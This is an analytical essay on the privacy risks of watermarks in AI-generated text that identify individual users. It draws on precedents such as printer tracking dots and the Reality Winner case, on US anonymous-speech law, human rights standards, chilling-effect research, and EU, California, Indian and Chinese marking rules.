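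An auditor who has the source code would still need evidence that the servers run that same code for every account, because the provider could run something else. That evidence would have to include a record of past settings and exceptions. The auditor would also have to examine the provider's linking records to find out whether it can connect a request identifier to a person.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, propose audits that include a certificate before a system goes on the market, signed detector reports and regular recalibration afterwards. These measures can show how reliably a provider detects its watermark, but a watermark that identifies every user could pass the same checks.

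## Who could use the link, and against whom

Nobody has publicly documented the use of a watermark in AI-generated text to identify a user, for harassment or any other purpose. But companies have used other hidden marks to identify people, and police and litigants already demand chatbot records.

The table shows what different people would need if a provider did mark each account's output differently.

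| Who | What they need | What they gain | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Nothing more, since it has the key, the detector and the linking records | The account behind any marked text it finds | Every user |
| A rogue employee | Access to the key and the account list | A name to sell or misuse | Anyone an outsider wants to find |
| A hacker | Copies of the key and the account list | Tracing that still works after the company discovers the theft | Everyone who has published marked text |
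| An employer with an enterprise account | Staff chat records, or a detector that reports staff numbers | The employee behind a leak or complaint | Whistleblowers, union organisers |
| A litigant with a subpoena | A court's permission, and a provider that still has the linking record | The name of a critic or source | Anonymous critics, journalists' sources |
| Police | A warrant and the same linking record | A suspect where they had none | Suspects, and people whose text somebody else copied |
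| A government that can compel marking | Control over how the provider marks chosen accounts | The pseudonymous writing of people it already watches | Dissidents, journalists |

*Watermarking & generative AI*, an article by the digital rights group Access Now, distinguishes marks that identify the AI model from marks that identify the person who prompted it. The group warns that marks identifying the person could help authorities identify dissidents or expose whistleblowers. It considers marks identifying the model less dangerous but not harmless, because a dyslexic person who used ChatGPT to make their writing clearer could face discrimination if the text is labeled as AI-generated. The group wants users to decide whether their output carries a mark and whether the mark identifies the model or the user.

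Some marks, such as the request identifier in Microsoft Paint's pictures, fit neither category.

### Hidden marks in games and e-mails

In 2012, players of the online game World of Warcraft found a faint repeating pattern in screenshots taken with the game's own function. According to Kotaku, a games news site, the pattern contained an account ID, the server and the time, but no password or private data. Players could make it visible by taking a screenshot of something white and sharpening the picture.

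The game's maker, Blizzard, could look up the account ID in its customer records. Kotaku suggested that the company might use it to trace rule-breaking or leaks of unreleased material, but didn't name any player Blizzard had caught this way. Outsiders couldn't get a name from the ID, but they could use it to tell that several characters belonged to the same player.

After Schneier (2012) wrote about the pattern in *Steganography in the Wild*, readers of his security blog argued about whether someone could use it to frame another person. One pointed out that players often modified the game program, so a cheater could load another account's ID just before taking a screenshot. Another replied that the mark would only give Blizzard a lead, which it would have to check against other records before acting. A third objected that a mark without cryptographic protection would be poor evidence in court.

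This trick wouldn't work on a chatbot that marks text on the company's servers, because users can't change the account number there. But checking still matters, because server logs protect an innocent customer only if the company looks at them before it closes the account.

Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in 2022 that Tesla had once sent its staff e-mails that looked identical, but each had its own sequence of single and double spaces between sentences. Nine gaps between sentences are enough for 512 different versions. If his account is right, the spacing in a leaked copy identified its recipient, who then had to leave. This is the closest precedent for what an employer could do with a per-user text watermark, although no AI was involved and the mark identified the person who received the text, not the one who wrote it.

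### Printer dots and the Reality Winner case

Many colour laser printers cover each page with a grid of tiny yellow dots. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the grid from one series of Xerox printers and found that it recorded the date, the time and the printer's serial number. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, acknowledged that it had an arrangement with some manufacturers.

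The tracking dots identify a printer, so an investigator also needs a sales record or a log of who used it. In this respect, they are much like a request identifier.

Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, sent a classified report to the news site The Intercept in 2017. According to court papers, the agency identified her through print records and a search of work computers, although many people believe that printer tracking dots exposed her. A reporter had shown the agency a copy of the report, and the agency noticed creases that suggested somebody had printed it and carried it out of the building. The agency found from its records that six people had printed the report. It then examined their work computers and found that only Winner had exchanged e-mails with The Intercept, apparently about a podcast.

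The FBI arrested Winner two days before The Intercept published the report. Outside researchers decoded the yellow dots in the posted copy only after publication, and the dots gave a printing date of 9 May 2017. The agency could have read the dots in the copy it received earlier, but the FBI's affidavit does not mention this, and the print records were enough without the dots.

The case also shows how little information investigators need once they have a short list. A mark that sorts users into only 16 groups would hide each person among millions of others on a popular chatbot. Among six suspects, it would do much less. If the groups were assigned at random, the chance that none of the other five shared the leaker's group would be

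$$\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^5 \approx 0.72.$$

So a four-bit mark would have singled out the leaker nearly three times in four.

Even a watermark that is the same for every user can help identify who wrote a text in a small group. Suppose a manager receives an anonymous complaint, and only three people in the department use Claude. If a detector finds Claude's watermark in the complaint, the manager will suspect those three. Some business customers have Anthropic's detector for compliance checks, but it would work just as well for an employer trying to find a critic.

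### Demands for the user behind a prompt

US investigators have already asked an AI company to identify the person who entered particular prompts. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it described as the first known warrant of this kind. While chatting with an undercover agent, a suspected administrator of child abuse websites had mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts and answers, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character. The warrant ordered OpenAI to provide information about the person who had entered the prompts, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet.

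According to Forbes, the investigators didn't appear to need OpenAI's data to identify the suspect, who had already revealed enough personal details to the agent. But the warrant shows that police can demand the name of the user who generated a text, even if it has no watermark, as long as they have the wording and the company still has the chat.

Other demands concern people whom investigators or opponents have already identified, so a watermark would add little. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) relays a Washington Post report on "a growing number of Americans" whose chats have become public in court. Law enforcement can seek these chats, as can companies and other opponents in civil cases. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns that chats can feel private but still be accessible.

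A civil lawsuit can also stop a provider from deleting records. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. The order covered many chats that users had deleted, and it applied to new chats until late September. The publishers were not trying to identify anybody, but a court could order a provider to keep a table of request identifiers in the same way, even if the provider had promised to delete it after 30 days.

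In the same case, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. If ChatGPT had encoded an account number in the wording of its answers, removing names would not have removed it, and anyone with the key to read it could have grouped the chats by user.

Courts apply special tests before they order the unmasking of an anonymous speaker, but the surest protection against such an order is not to have the information. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) gives the example of a news organisation that publishes pictures of human rights abuses. The organisation wants to confirm that one of its photographers took a picture without being able to tell which one, so that nobody can force it to reveal the name.

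Employers rarely need a court order to find out which employee wrote something with the company's chatbot. OpenAI, for example, lets its enterprise customers export their employees' conversations for compliance, and an employer can search these for a leaked sentence. If each employee's output also carried a watermark with a separate number that the employer could read, the employer could identify a whistleblower who had used the chatbot to draft a complaint, even if the chats had been deleted. An employee's chats on a private account would not appear in the employer's records, but a subpoena to the provider could still identify them.

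### Insiders and intruders

A case at Twitter shows how rogue employees can misuse account records. According to US prosecutors, two employees looked up users for Saudi Arabia in 2014 and 2015. One of them viewed data on more than 6,000 accounts, including those of people who criticised the Saudi government, and later fled to Saudi Arabia. A jury convicted the other in 2022. The case did not involve watermarks. The employees had access to e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and the critics' posts already showed which accounts to look up.

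A rogue employee at an AI company who wanted to learn who wrote a pseudonymous essay would usually have to find out which chatbot account helped write it. The employee could search stored chats for the same text, but many companies log and restrict such searches. A per-user watermark would let the employee copy the key and the account list once and then trace essays at home, leaving the company no record of each search.

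People outside the company may also see chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported in September 2026 on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that workers at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The allegation does not involve tracing published text, which would also require a key or the linking records.

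A hacker who wanted to trace text would need the same things as a rogue employee, but might steal them separately. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on its developer site. The data included names, e-mail addresses and user or organisation IDs of some developers. It contained no chats, and OpenAI had not said that it put such IDs into its output. But if a provider used account IDs as the watermark's payload, a similar theft would give the thief the list of names, and the thief would need only the key that reads the watermark.

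A stolen key is also hard to make harmless. A stolen password is useless once the company replaces it, but replacing a watermark key protects only future texts, because everything users have already published still carries the old mark. Request identifiers limit the damage better, because the thief could not trace any text whose row in the table the provider had erased before the theft.

### A government that chooses whom to mark

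Police with an ordinary warrant get records that already exist, but a government that can compel marking could make the provider create new ones. It might give the company a list of journalists and require a separate watermark key for each. If one of them then used the chatbot to write a text long enough for the watermark to be detected, and published it under a pseudonym, the government could link the pseudonym to that journalist.

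Tracing a short list of users is easier than tracing everyone. By the earlier arithmetic for chance matches, an average text would need about 225 free choices if the provider had 1,000 keys to search, and about 363 if it had 100 million. Outside testers would also be unlikely to notice watermarks in the output of so few accounts.

No public evidence shows that any government has ordered this for AI output, but governments have made related demands of technology companies. In 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one customer of Lavabit, an encrypted e-mail service, and obtained an order for the private keys that protected the traffic of all its roughly 400,000 customers. Lavabit's owner eventually surrendered the keys and shut down the service. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software to help it break into a single iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after it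 found another way in, so the courts never settled whether Apple had to comply.

Neither case involved watermarks, but together they cover what a government would need: a company's secret key and a change to its software aimed at one person. The printer dots suggest that manufacturers could also agree to add an identifier to every product without notifying users. Some labelling laws already require identifiers in generated files.

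### What could go wrong with Content Credentials

The most detailed study of these risks deals with Content Credentials, not watermarks. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, launched *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* in July 2026. The report works through seven hypothetical scenarios in which the credentials endanger someone. About thirty experts reviewed it, according to WITNESS (2026). A separate research paper sets out the technical analysis behind it.

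In a scenario that Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quoted in August, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that supports Content Credentials because her distributors require it. The setup asks for her name, e-mail address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened. Months later, she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file includes her name.

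The filmmaker doesn't use AI. Readable text in the file's metadata identifies her, so nobody needs a secret key, a detector or a subpoena to find out who she is.

In a second scenario, a human rights organisation takes much more care to hide its identity. It removes its name from the credentials of its war crimes footage, but the credentials still contain the editing tool's signature. The same signature appears in videos the organisation has published under its own name. A hostile government can search for the signature through services that index credentials and, because few people in the region use the tool, link the footage to the organisation. This is another case of the short-list problem, because a signature shared by thousands of users worldwide may belong to only one group in a war zone.

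In other scenarios, a government uses an "anti-disinformation" law to find a reporter, a local newsroom tries to hide its part in an investigation with a foreign partner, and a video producer believes he is anonymous. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, also describes a scenario in which a person loses a chance at a role after verifying content that a government considered ideologically unsuitable.

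WITNESS identifies three kinds of cause: regulators who misuse the system, powerful organisations that take control of its architecture, and products that implement it badly. A regulator can cause harm without intending to. A law requiring journalists to register with a national authority before signing their work would need no change to the technical standard, and the software would process it in the same way as a legitimate requirement to identify the author.

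These scenarios are technically plausible, but WITNESS does not present them as real cases, and they can't show how often such things happen. Older kinds of metadata, however, have exposed people. In 2005 the serial killer Dennis Rader sent a floppy disk to a television station in Wichita, Kansas. A deleted Word document on it contained the name of his church and recorded that "Dennis" had last changed the file. Police found Rader through the church and confirmed the identification with DNA. The same kind of record could also reveal a whistleblower.

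C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, partly addresses this in its *Due Diligence Actions*, which says that the system is optional and that, since version 2.0, the statements controlled by the standard cannot include explicit personal information. But the filmmaker's name gets into the file through an identity extension written by a separate group. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) reports that C2PA removed references to human identity from its main specifications in January 2024. The separate group first met a month later and approved its own specification for attaching identities that September. Anyone who wants to know what a file reveals therefore has to check the extensions as well.

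For their report for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, Kaye and Dixon studied the technical specifications, followed public discussions among developers and interviewed people who had worked with the system. They found that the credentials affect privacy, identity and how software judges whether content is trustworthy. Metadata can include the exact place and time of a recording, the device, the editing history and the creator. Labels for ordinary readers usually show much less than connected companies can retrieve by machine.

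Users can remove some kinds of sensitive information but not others. Removal may also fail if a watermark or fingerprint leads to an online store of credentials, where somebody may find an earlier version that still contains the information. C2PA acknowledges this in its own assessment of possible harms, along with possible misuse by states. Kaye and Dixon add that software may treat a file as less trustworthy if its credentials are missing. The filmmaker could strip everything from her clip, but the people she sent it to would then have less reason to believe it.

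WITNESS regards the technology as important for restoring trust in genuine footage and wants to keep it, but calls for red lines and governance mechanisms before harm occurs. Jacobo Castellanos, the lead author, says governance may have the most effect of anything the report proposes and gets the least attention. That emphasis fits the scenarios. The filmmaker needed software that left her name out unless she chose to add it, and a better signature would not have helped her.

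### How checking content can expose the person who checks it

WITNESS also warns of a risk to people who only view content. When someone verifies a picture's Content Credentials, the software may contact an outside server to fetch the credentials or check a certificate. The server can then record the person's IP address, their approximate location, the time and which picture they checked. According to the passages Techdirt quotes, the C2PA specifications don't require software to tell people about this or ask for their consent. Over time, such logs could show who in a country had been examining footage of a protest. Software can avoid creating this record by checking credentials stored inside the file without contacting a server.

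A secret-key text watermark is harder to check privately, because anyone without the key must send the text to someone who has it. Anthropic approves applicants for its detector, so it can know who submits each text. Whether a query leaves a lasting record depends on what the provider logs and how long it keeps the logs.

A detector query could also expose someone other than the person who makes it. Suppose a clerk uses a chatbot to draft a memo about safety violations and sends it anonymously to a journalist, who runs it through the provider's detector. The provider now has the text and the name of the newsroom. If it also stores chats, it can search them for the memo and find the clerk's account, even though the watermark is the same for every user. The journalist's check would then have linked the clerk to the newsroom, and a litigant or government could demand the records of the chat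 and the query.

The journalist could submit only a harmless extract, but short extracts are hard to test. If the wording is unchanged, even a short extract could be enough for the provider to find the original chat.

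## Anonymous speech and the case for tracing abuse

A watermark that shows only that an AI wrote a text does little for the victims of fraud. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that runs romance scams, winning people's affection and persuading them to send money. The victims won't think to check its messages for a watermark. If a dating site detects the mark and bans the bot, the scammer can switch to another site. But once a victim discovers the scam, the messages become evidence. If the watermark identified the scammer's account, the provider could shut it down and the police could look for its owner.

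Tracing could also help people who don't yet know that they are victims, because the provider could stop every conversation run from the same account and warn the people on the other end. Romance scams also involve a lot of text. By the earlier arithmetic for chance matches, picking one account out of 100 million takes about 2,500 words, which a victim would have received after 100 messages of 25 words.

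Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had found such a bot on the messaging service Telegram. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and offered Claude as a tool for writing to victims. A per-user mark in those messages would have led to the bot's operator, not to the scammers who used it. That would still have been useful, but Claude's text carried no watermark at the time, and Anthropic found the bot without one.

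### Which abuses need a mark in every user's output

Marking everyone's output makes sense only if it catches abuse that a provider can't catch by watching for suspicious accounts.

| Abuse | What a provider can do without a per-user mark | What the mark would add |
|---|---|---|
| Romance scams and other fraud | Look for accounts that run many similar conversations, and search stored chats for a victim's messages | A way to trace long exchanges after the chats are gone |
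| Sexual deepfakes | Refuse the request and record the attempt | A lead from a picture that got past the filter |
| Large-scale manipulation | Look for accounts that mass-produce posts | A link between posts on different sites, if together they contain enough text |

Sexual deepfakes are the strongest case for some kind of identifier. The victim may have only the picture, and a single picture can hold a full identifier, while a short message can't. But the identifier doesn't have to identify an account, since a request identifier like the one in Microsoft Paint's pictures would be enough. Victims usually need most urgently to have the picture taken down, and a website can do that without knowing who made it.

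The case for tracing manipulation is weaker. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down accounts behind five covert influence operations, although it had not released its text watermark. Propaganda posts are often too short to trace individually, and an operator can spread the work over many accounts.

In all three cases, a careful criminal can use a stolen account, reword the text or run an open model that adds no watermark. Cohen and colleagues accept that determined attackers can defeat watermarks but argue that a little extra work can make abuse much harder. That is true for careless criminals, who are probably numerous, but the watermark would also be in the text of everyone who had no reason to avoid it.

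Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because the provider has to examine their chats. A provider that read per-user marks only after a victim complained, and did no other monitoring, might intrude on its users less. But providers already monitor for abuse, so they would be using the marks in addition to monitoring. The marks would mainly help trace long texts from accounts that monitoring had missed and whose chats the provider no longer had.

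### Anonymous leaflets and the US Constitution

In *Talley v. State of California* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people responsible for it. Manuel Talley had distributed handbills calling for a boycott of businesses that, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia article *Talley v. California*, refused to hire minorities. The Court reasoned that the ordinance would discourage people from distributing information, and that persecuted groups had often relied on anonymity to criticise oppressive laws. The city had defended the ordinance as a way to identify people responsible for fraud and libel. The Court replied that the ordinance covered all handbills, and left open whether a narrower one would be valid.

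The U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995) went further. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in 1988, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to name its author, and the state's elections commission fined her $100, though nobody suggested that her leaflets were false.

Ohio argued that names help voters judge a text and help the state catch fraud. The Court answered that an author's identity is part of a document's content, and that the author may include it or leave it out. It took the concern about fraud more seriously but noted that Ohio already had laws against false campaign statements. The naming rule only helped enforce those laws, and it applied equally to people who told the truth. Ohio also hadn't explained why it could enforce those laws more easily against anonymous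 authors than against wrongdoers who gave false names. A scammer could likewise avoid being traced by using a chatbot account in somebody else's name.

The Court ruled seven to two in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995). In dissent, Scalia pointed out that every state except California had some law of this kind. The majority allowed that a more limited identification requirement might be justified.

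A hidden mark is less intrusive than a printed name in one respect, because McIntyre's neighbours couldn't have read it. The Supreme Court has treated the timing and visibility of identification as important. In 1999 it struck down a Colorado rule that made people wear name badges while collecting petition signatures, but it was less troubled by an affidavit they signed afterwards. A government that required per-user watermarks could compare them to the affidavit. But a traced leaflet reveals what its author thinks, which the *McIntyre* opinion called "particularly intrusive", whereas the affidavit shows only that someone collected signatures for a petition. The Court has not ruled on a mark of this kind.

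### What a plaintiff must show to unmask a critic

Many US courts test whether a plaintiff has a real case before ordering a company to name an anonymous speaker. The New Jersey Superior Court (2001) set out an influential test in a case brought by Dendrite, a company that sold software to drug makers. Someone using the name "xxplrr" had posted nine comments about Dendrite on a Yahoo! message board, some of which accused it of changing its accounting to increase its reported earnings. Dendrite said this was false and wanted Yahoo! to identify the writer.

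Under the *Dendrite* test, a plaintiff must try to notify the speaker and give them time to object, quote the exact statements at issue, and produce evidence for every element of the claim. If the evidence is sufficient, the judge weighs its strength and the need for the name against the speaker's right to anonymity. The company Dendrite lost because it hadn't shown that the comments had harmed it.

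In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Cahill, a local politician in Delaware, wanted the name of a blogger who called himself "Proud Citizen". A lower court had required only that Cahill sue in good faith. The state's supreme court found this too weak because even a "silly or trivial claim" could meet it (EFF, 2005). It instead required plaintiffs to notify the speaker and present enough evidence for the case to go to trial. According to DMLP, a legal guide for online publishers, plaintiffs need evidence only for the points within their control. A politician can show that a statement is false, for instance, but can hardly prove what an unknown writer was thinking. Cahill failed the test, largely because readers would have taken the posts as opinion.

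Courts in other states adopted similar rules. In *Mobilisa v. Doe*, an Arizona court chose a three-step test, and in *Independent Newspapers, Inc. v. Zebulon J. Brodie*, the Maryland Court of Appeals listed five steps that closely follow *Dendrite*.

Watermarks would disrupt the order of these steps. Dendrite knew which pseudonym had written the posts and could post a notice on the same message board. If a company wants to sue over an anonymous leaflet, nobody knows whom to notify until the provider has read the mark. A judge could order the provider to read the mark, notify the account holder and keep the name secret until the judge has heard both sides. The requirement to quote exact statements would also become more important, because the watermark may cover only a harmless passage, like the charity worker's summary in the earlier example. A judge should ask whether the marked passages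 are the ones the plaintiff complains about.

The tests protect speakers only if the plaintiff needs a court order. Yahoo!'s privacy policy at the time let the company disclose a user's details when it believed this was necessary to identify someone who might be breaking its terms or injuring others. A chatbot provider with a similar policy could read the watermark and disclose the user's name without a judge considering the evidence.

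### Anonymity in human rights law

The First Amendment applies only in the United States. For the rest of the world, the most useful guide is David Kaye's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2015), which he wrote as the United Nations' independent expert on freedom of expression. His recommendations aren't binding, but they interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the states that have joined it, of which there were 168 by then. During drafting of the treaty, someone proposed the words "anonymity is not permitted". The drafters refused, partly because authors sometimes need protection and partly because the clause might have outlawed pen names.

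Kaye argues that a government may restrict anonymity only if it passes three tests:

- **Legality.** The restriction must rest on a precise and public law that doesn't leave officials free to apply it as they like.
- **Legitimate aim.** It must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** It must be the least intrusive measure that could work.

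He also wants a court or another independent body to supervise each restriction.

A law that required a per-user mark in all AI output could meet the first two tests but would probably fail the third. Nearly all the marked text would come from people who had done nothing wrong. In a discussion of secret access to encrypted messages, Kaye wrote that general restrictions on huge numbers of people would "almost certainly fail to satisfy proportionality" if nobody assessed individual cases. The government would have to show why account monitoring or a request identifier wouldn't be enough.

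Kaye prefers orders to decrypt particular messages over orders to surrender the encryption key, because the key could expose far more than the investigation requires. Similarly, a court could order a provider to trace one text without giving police the means to trace others. Kaye also warns against collecting everyone's encryption keys in one place, since an attacker could steal them all. A provider's list of per-user watermark keys would carry the same risk.

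Governments often ignore these standards. When Kaye wrote, nearly 50 African countries required or were about to require people to register SIM cards in their own names. The European Court of Human Rights also accepts some limits on anonymity. But South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down laws against anonymity in 2012.

Kaye also argues that the treaty allows limits on expression but none on the right to hold opinions, and that people now hold opinions partly in files, search histories and email archives. This matters for chatbots because someone may think through a political question with one and never publish a word. A watermark in that private draft does no harm until somebody obtains the text and reads the mark, but fear of this could affect what the user dares to ask.

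### When the provider is a private company

The First Amendment restrains governments, so a provider that decides on its own to mark each user's text doesn't violate *Talley* or *McIntyre*. A few state constitutions also restrain some private conduct. The *Dendrite* opinion notes that New Jersey's right to free speech protects against "unreasonably restrictive and oppressive conduct by private entities". The cases it cites for this mostly concerned leafleting in shopping malls, so a claim against a watermark would be new.

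A contract can make a per-user watermark look voluntary. The user accepts terms that mention it, or an employer agrees to it on behalf of staff who never see the contract. This consent means little if all the good chatbots have the same terms, and it doesn't cover a person whose words someone else pasted into a chat.

If a law requires the mark, the government is responsible for it even though a company writes the software, and constitutional and human rights limits apply. The same can be true when officials pressure a company informally. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech for them. But coercion may be hard to prove if manufacturers agree to help, as some printer makers did with the Secret Service.

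The state is also involved when a court orders a company to identify a user from a watermark the company added voluntarily. The *Dendrite* and *Cahill* tests could then protect the user, at least in civil cases, though criminal investigators work under different rules.

Human rights law applies to companies indirectly. Kaye writes that states must protect people's privacy from private as well as official interference, and that people need to be told when someone has compromised it. He does not try to settle what companies owe their users, but he urges companies to permit anonymous communication. When a company adds a watermark voluntarily, a user's main protections are therefore privacy law, consumer law and the option to stop using the service.

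### Is text written with AI help the user's speech?

A person who asks a chatbot for an argument, reads the answer and decides to publish it is making a statement of their own, though a defender of tracing might say that *McIntyre* protects authors and that this person isn't one. McIntyre had help too. She wrote on a home computer, paid a professional printer for copies, and had her son and a friend put some of them on car windshields. The Court readily treated the leaflets as her statement. Politicians make the same kind of choice when they deliver speeches that somebody else wrote, and those speeches are still considered theirs.

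The claim is weaker if nobody reads the text before it goes out, as with a bot that posts thousands of comments by itself. The law doesn't protect fraud, whether a person or a machine chose the words.

Courts have barely begun to address these questions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The company was claiming protection for what its chatbot had written to a teenager, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the words are protected when a user adopts and publishes them.

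Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, objects that a watermark shows only whether someone used AI, whatever kind of help it gave. He points to a rating site that uses a five-step scale instead. The kind of help matters for judging who wrote something, but much less for judging who needs anonymity. A tenant who publishes a complaint about a landlord risks the same retaliation whether the tenant or a chatbot chose the words.

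### Do people censor themselves when they feel watched?

The argument for anonymity depends on people saying less when they fear exposure. Courts and scholars have long doubted that anyone could prove this, since researchers would have to count things that people didn't say. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance because the claimed harm was too speculative.

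In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks made the NSA's internet surveillance front-page news. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) compared traffic before and after the leaks to 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The data covered 32 months and 81 million page views. Average monthly views fell 19 percent, from about 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards.

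Penney then estimated the sudden drop in June separately from the longer trend. He left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had greatly increased its traffic. Views of the other 47 articles dropped by just under 25 percent. But traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15 percent that month, which leaves around 10 percentage points that the leaks might explain.

He also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with others that readers had less reason to avoid. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26 percent, while views of 34 articles about infrastructure fell by only 2 percent. The result for 23 articles about security agencies is less clear. Their views fell by 19 percent, which Penney describes in the text as statistically insignificant, although his appendix lists a p-value of 0.01. After he corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble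 each other, the drop was 25 percent for the sensitive articles and 7 percent for those about security agencies, a wider gap than before.

The longer trend is better evidence. Views of the sensitive articles had been rising by about 26,000 a month before June, and in Penney's model they fell by about 12,000 a month afterwards. The comparison groups showed no significant change of direction. But the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have drawn extra readers to articles about terrorism, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. Penney acknowledges that he had no true control group and couldn't tell whether people read about the same subjects elsewhere. An earlier study found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent, a drop that Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* describes as short-lived.

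These results are about reading under government surveillance, so we can't use them to predict how many people would stop publishing because of a per-user watermark. They do suggest that people respond more to the belief that they are being watched than to actually being watched, since the surveillance had been going on for years before readers heard about it and changed their behaviour. If so, a false rumour of a watermark might deter people from publishing, even though a real one kept secret would not.

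In a 2016 experiment with 255 people, communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed some of them a reminder that the NSA monitors what citizens do online. All of them then read an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State and said how willing they would be to comment on it, share it or like it. The reminder made people less willing to speak if they thought most others disagreed with them, but mainly among those who considered the surveillance justified. It had little effect on people who thought it unjustified.

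This is closer to the situation of someone deciding whether to publish, and random assignment makes it easier to identify the cause. But participants only reported what they would do, and only about one post on one subject. The effect also depended on their opinions, so the experiment doesn't support a claim that surveillance silences people in general.

There is less research on chatbot users. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), people used a chatbot with a panel that drew attention to private information in their prompts. Seven participants said the study had made them think more about privacy or become more careful about what they submitted. One had previously asked ChatGPT to answer e-mails without checking them for private details, and now removed or faked such details where possible. This is sensible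 caution rather than lost speech, and it concerns what people type into a chatbot, whereas a per-user watermark is in the chatbot's output.

Researchers could test the effect of watermarks directly by telling one randomly chosen group that their chatbot's text carried their account number, then asking everyone to write an anonymous complaint. They could compare what the groups wrote and how many people gave up the chatbot. The warning could be a single sentence in the chatbot's introduction. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) varied introductions in a similar way: one chatbot described itself as a friendly stranger that wouldn't remember what people told it, and another as a companion that would.

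### Who bears the cost

A fluent writer can give up the chatbot with little inconvenience, but someone who writes in a second language, or who has a disability that makes writing slow or painful, may not publish at all without it. Masnick expects watermarking to do the most harm to the people who benefit most from AI. He is writing about accusations of cheating, but per-user marks would also harm these people most.

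A mark can identify only people who let the model choose many of their words. Suppose two people each publish an anonymous essay of 2,500 words, and both wrote their own arguments. One wrote in English and had a chatbot correct 5 percent of the words. At the earlier rate of 8 free choices in 55 words, the corrections contain about 18 marked choices, far too few to trace. The other wrote in Vietnamese and had the chatbot translate everything. The translation contains about 363 marked choices, enough to pick one account out of 100 million about half the time.

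Per-user watermarks could also expose the people who take the most care to stay anonymous. An employee who fears that colleagues will recognise their style may ask a chatbot to rewrite a complaint in neutral prose. The watermark would then put the employee's account number into the complaint.

Some users could avoid the problem by running an open model on their own computer, but that takes money and technical skill. Screen readers, translation apps and workplace tools often have a built-in chatbot, and people who depend on them can't choose a different chatbot.

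Watermark detectors should be less likely than older AI detectors to wrongly flag second-language writers, because they check for a secret pattern rather than style. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven of the older detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. A provider can offer this fairer detection with one watermark shared by all users, which doesn't identify anyone.

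## What the law requires, permits and forbids

No marking law in the European Union, California, India or China requires a provider to put a user's name or account number into its output. But California, India and China require some kind of identifier in AI-generated files. Tracing that identifier to a person depends on whether the provider must keep records linking it to an account and must check who holds the account. China requires both. The table gives the rules as of early December 2026.

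| | Must output carry a mark? | Must the mark include an identifier? | May it identify a user? | Must the provider keep linking records? | Who can see them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, including text | No | Only if the provider has a legal basis and tells the user | No | Article 50(2) sets no rule on detector access; users can request their own data |
| California | Images, video and audio, but not text | Yes, "a unique identifier" | No ban, but the public checking tool may not show personal information without consent | No | Anyone can check a file with the provider's free tool |
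| India | Realistic images, video and audio, but not text | Yes, where feasible | Not required, not expressly banned | Registration details, for 180 days after an account closes | Government agencies with a lawful order; victims in some cases |
| China | Yes, including text files | Yes, the provider's name or code and a content number | Not required, not expressly banned | Yes, for at least six months if the output has no visible label | Platforms read the metadata; authorities can demand the logs |

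Police and courts in all four places can also demand records that a provider keeps by choice.

### The EU's duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible. The article doesn't mention users, accounts or identifiers, so it doesn't require marks that identify individual users, and a provider can comply by using the same watermark key for every user.

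The article exempts systems to the extent that they only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. The Act therefore doesn't require a mark when a chatbot only corrects a text's spelling, though a provider may find it simpler to mark everything. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and the transition period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December.

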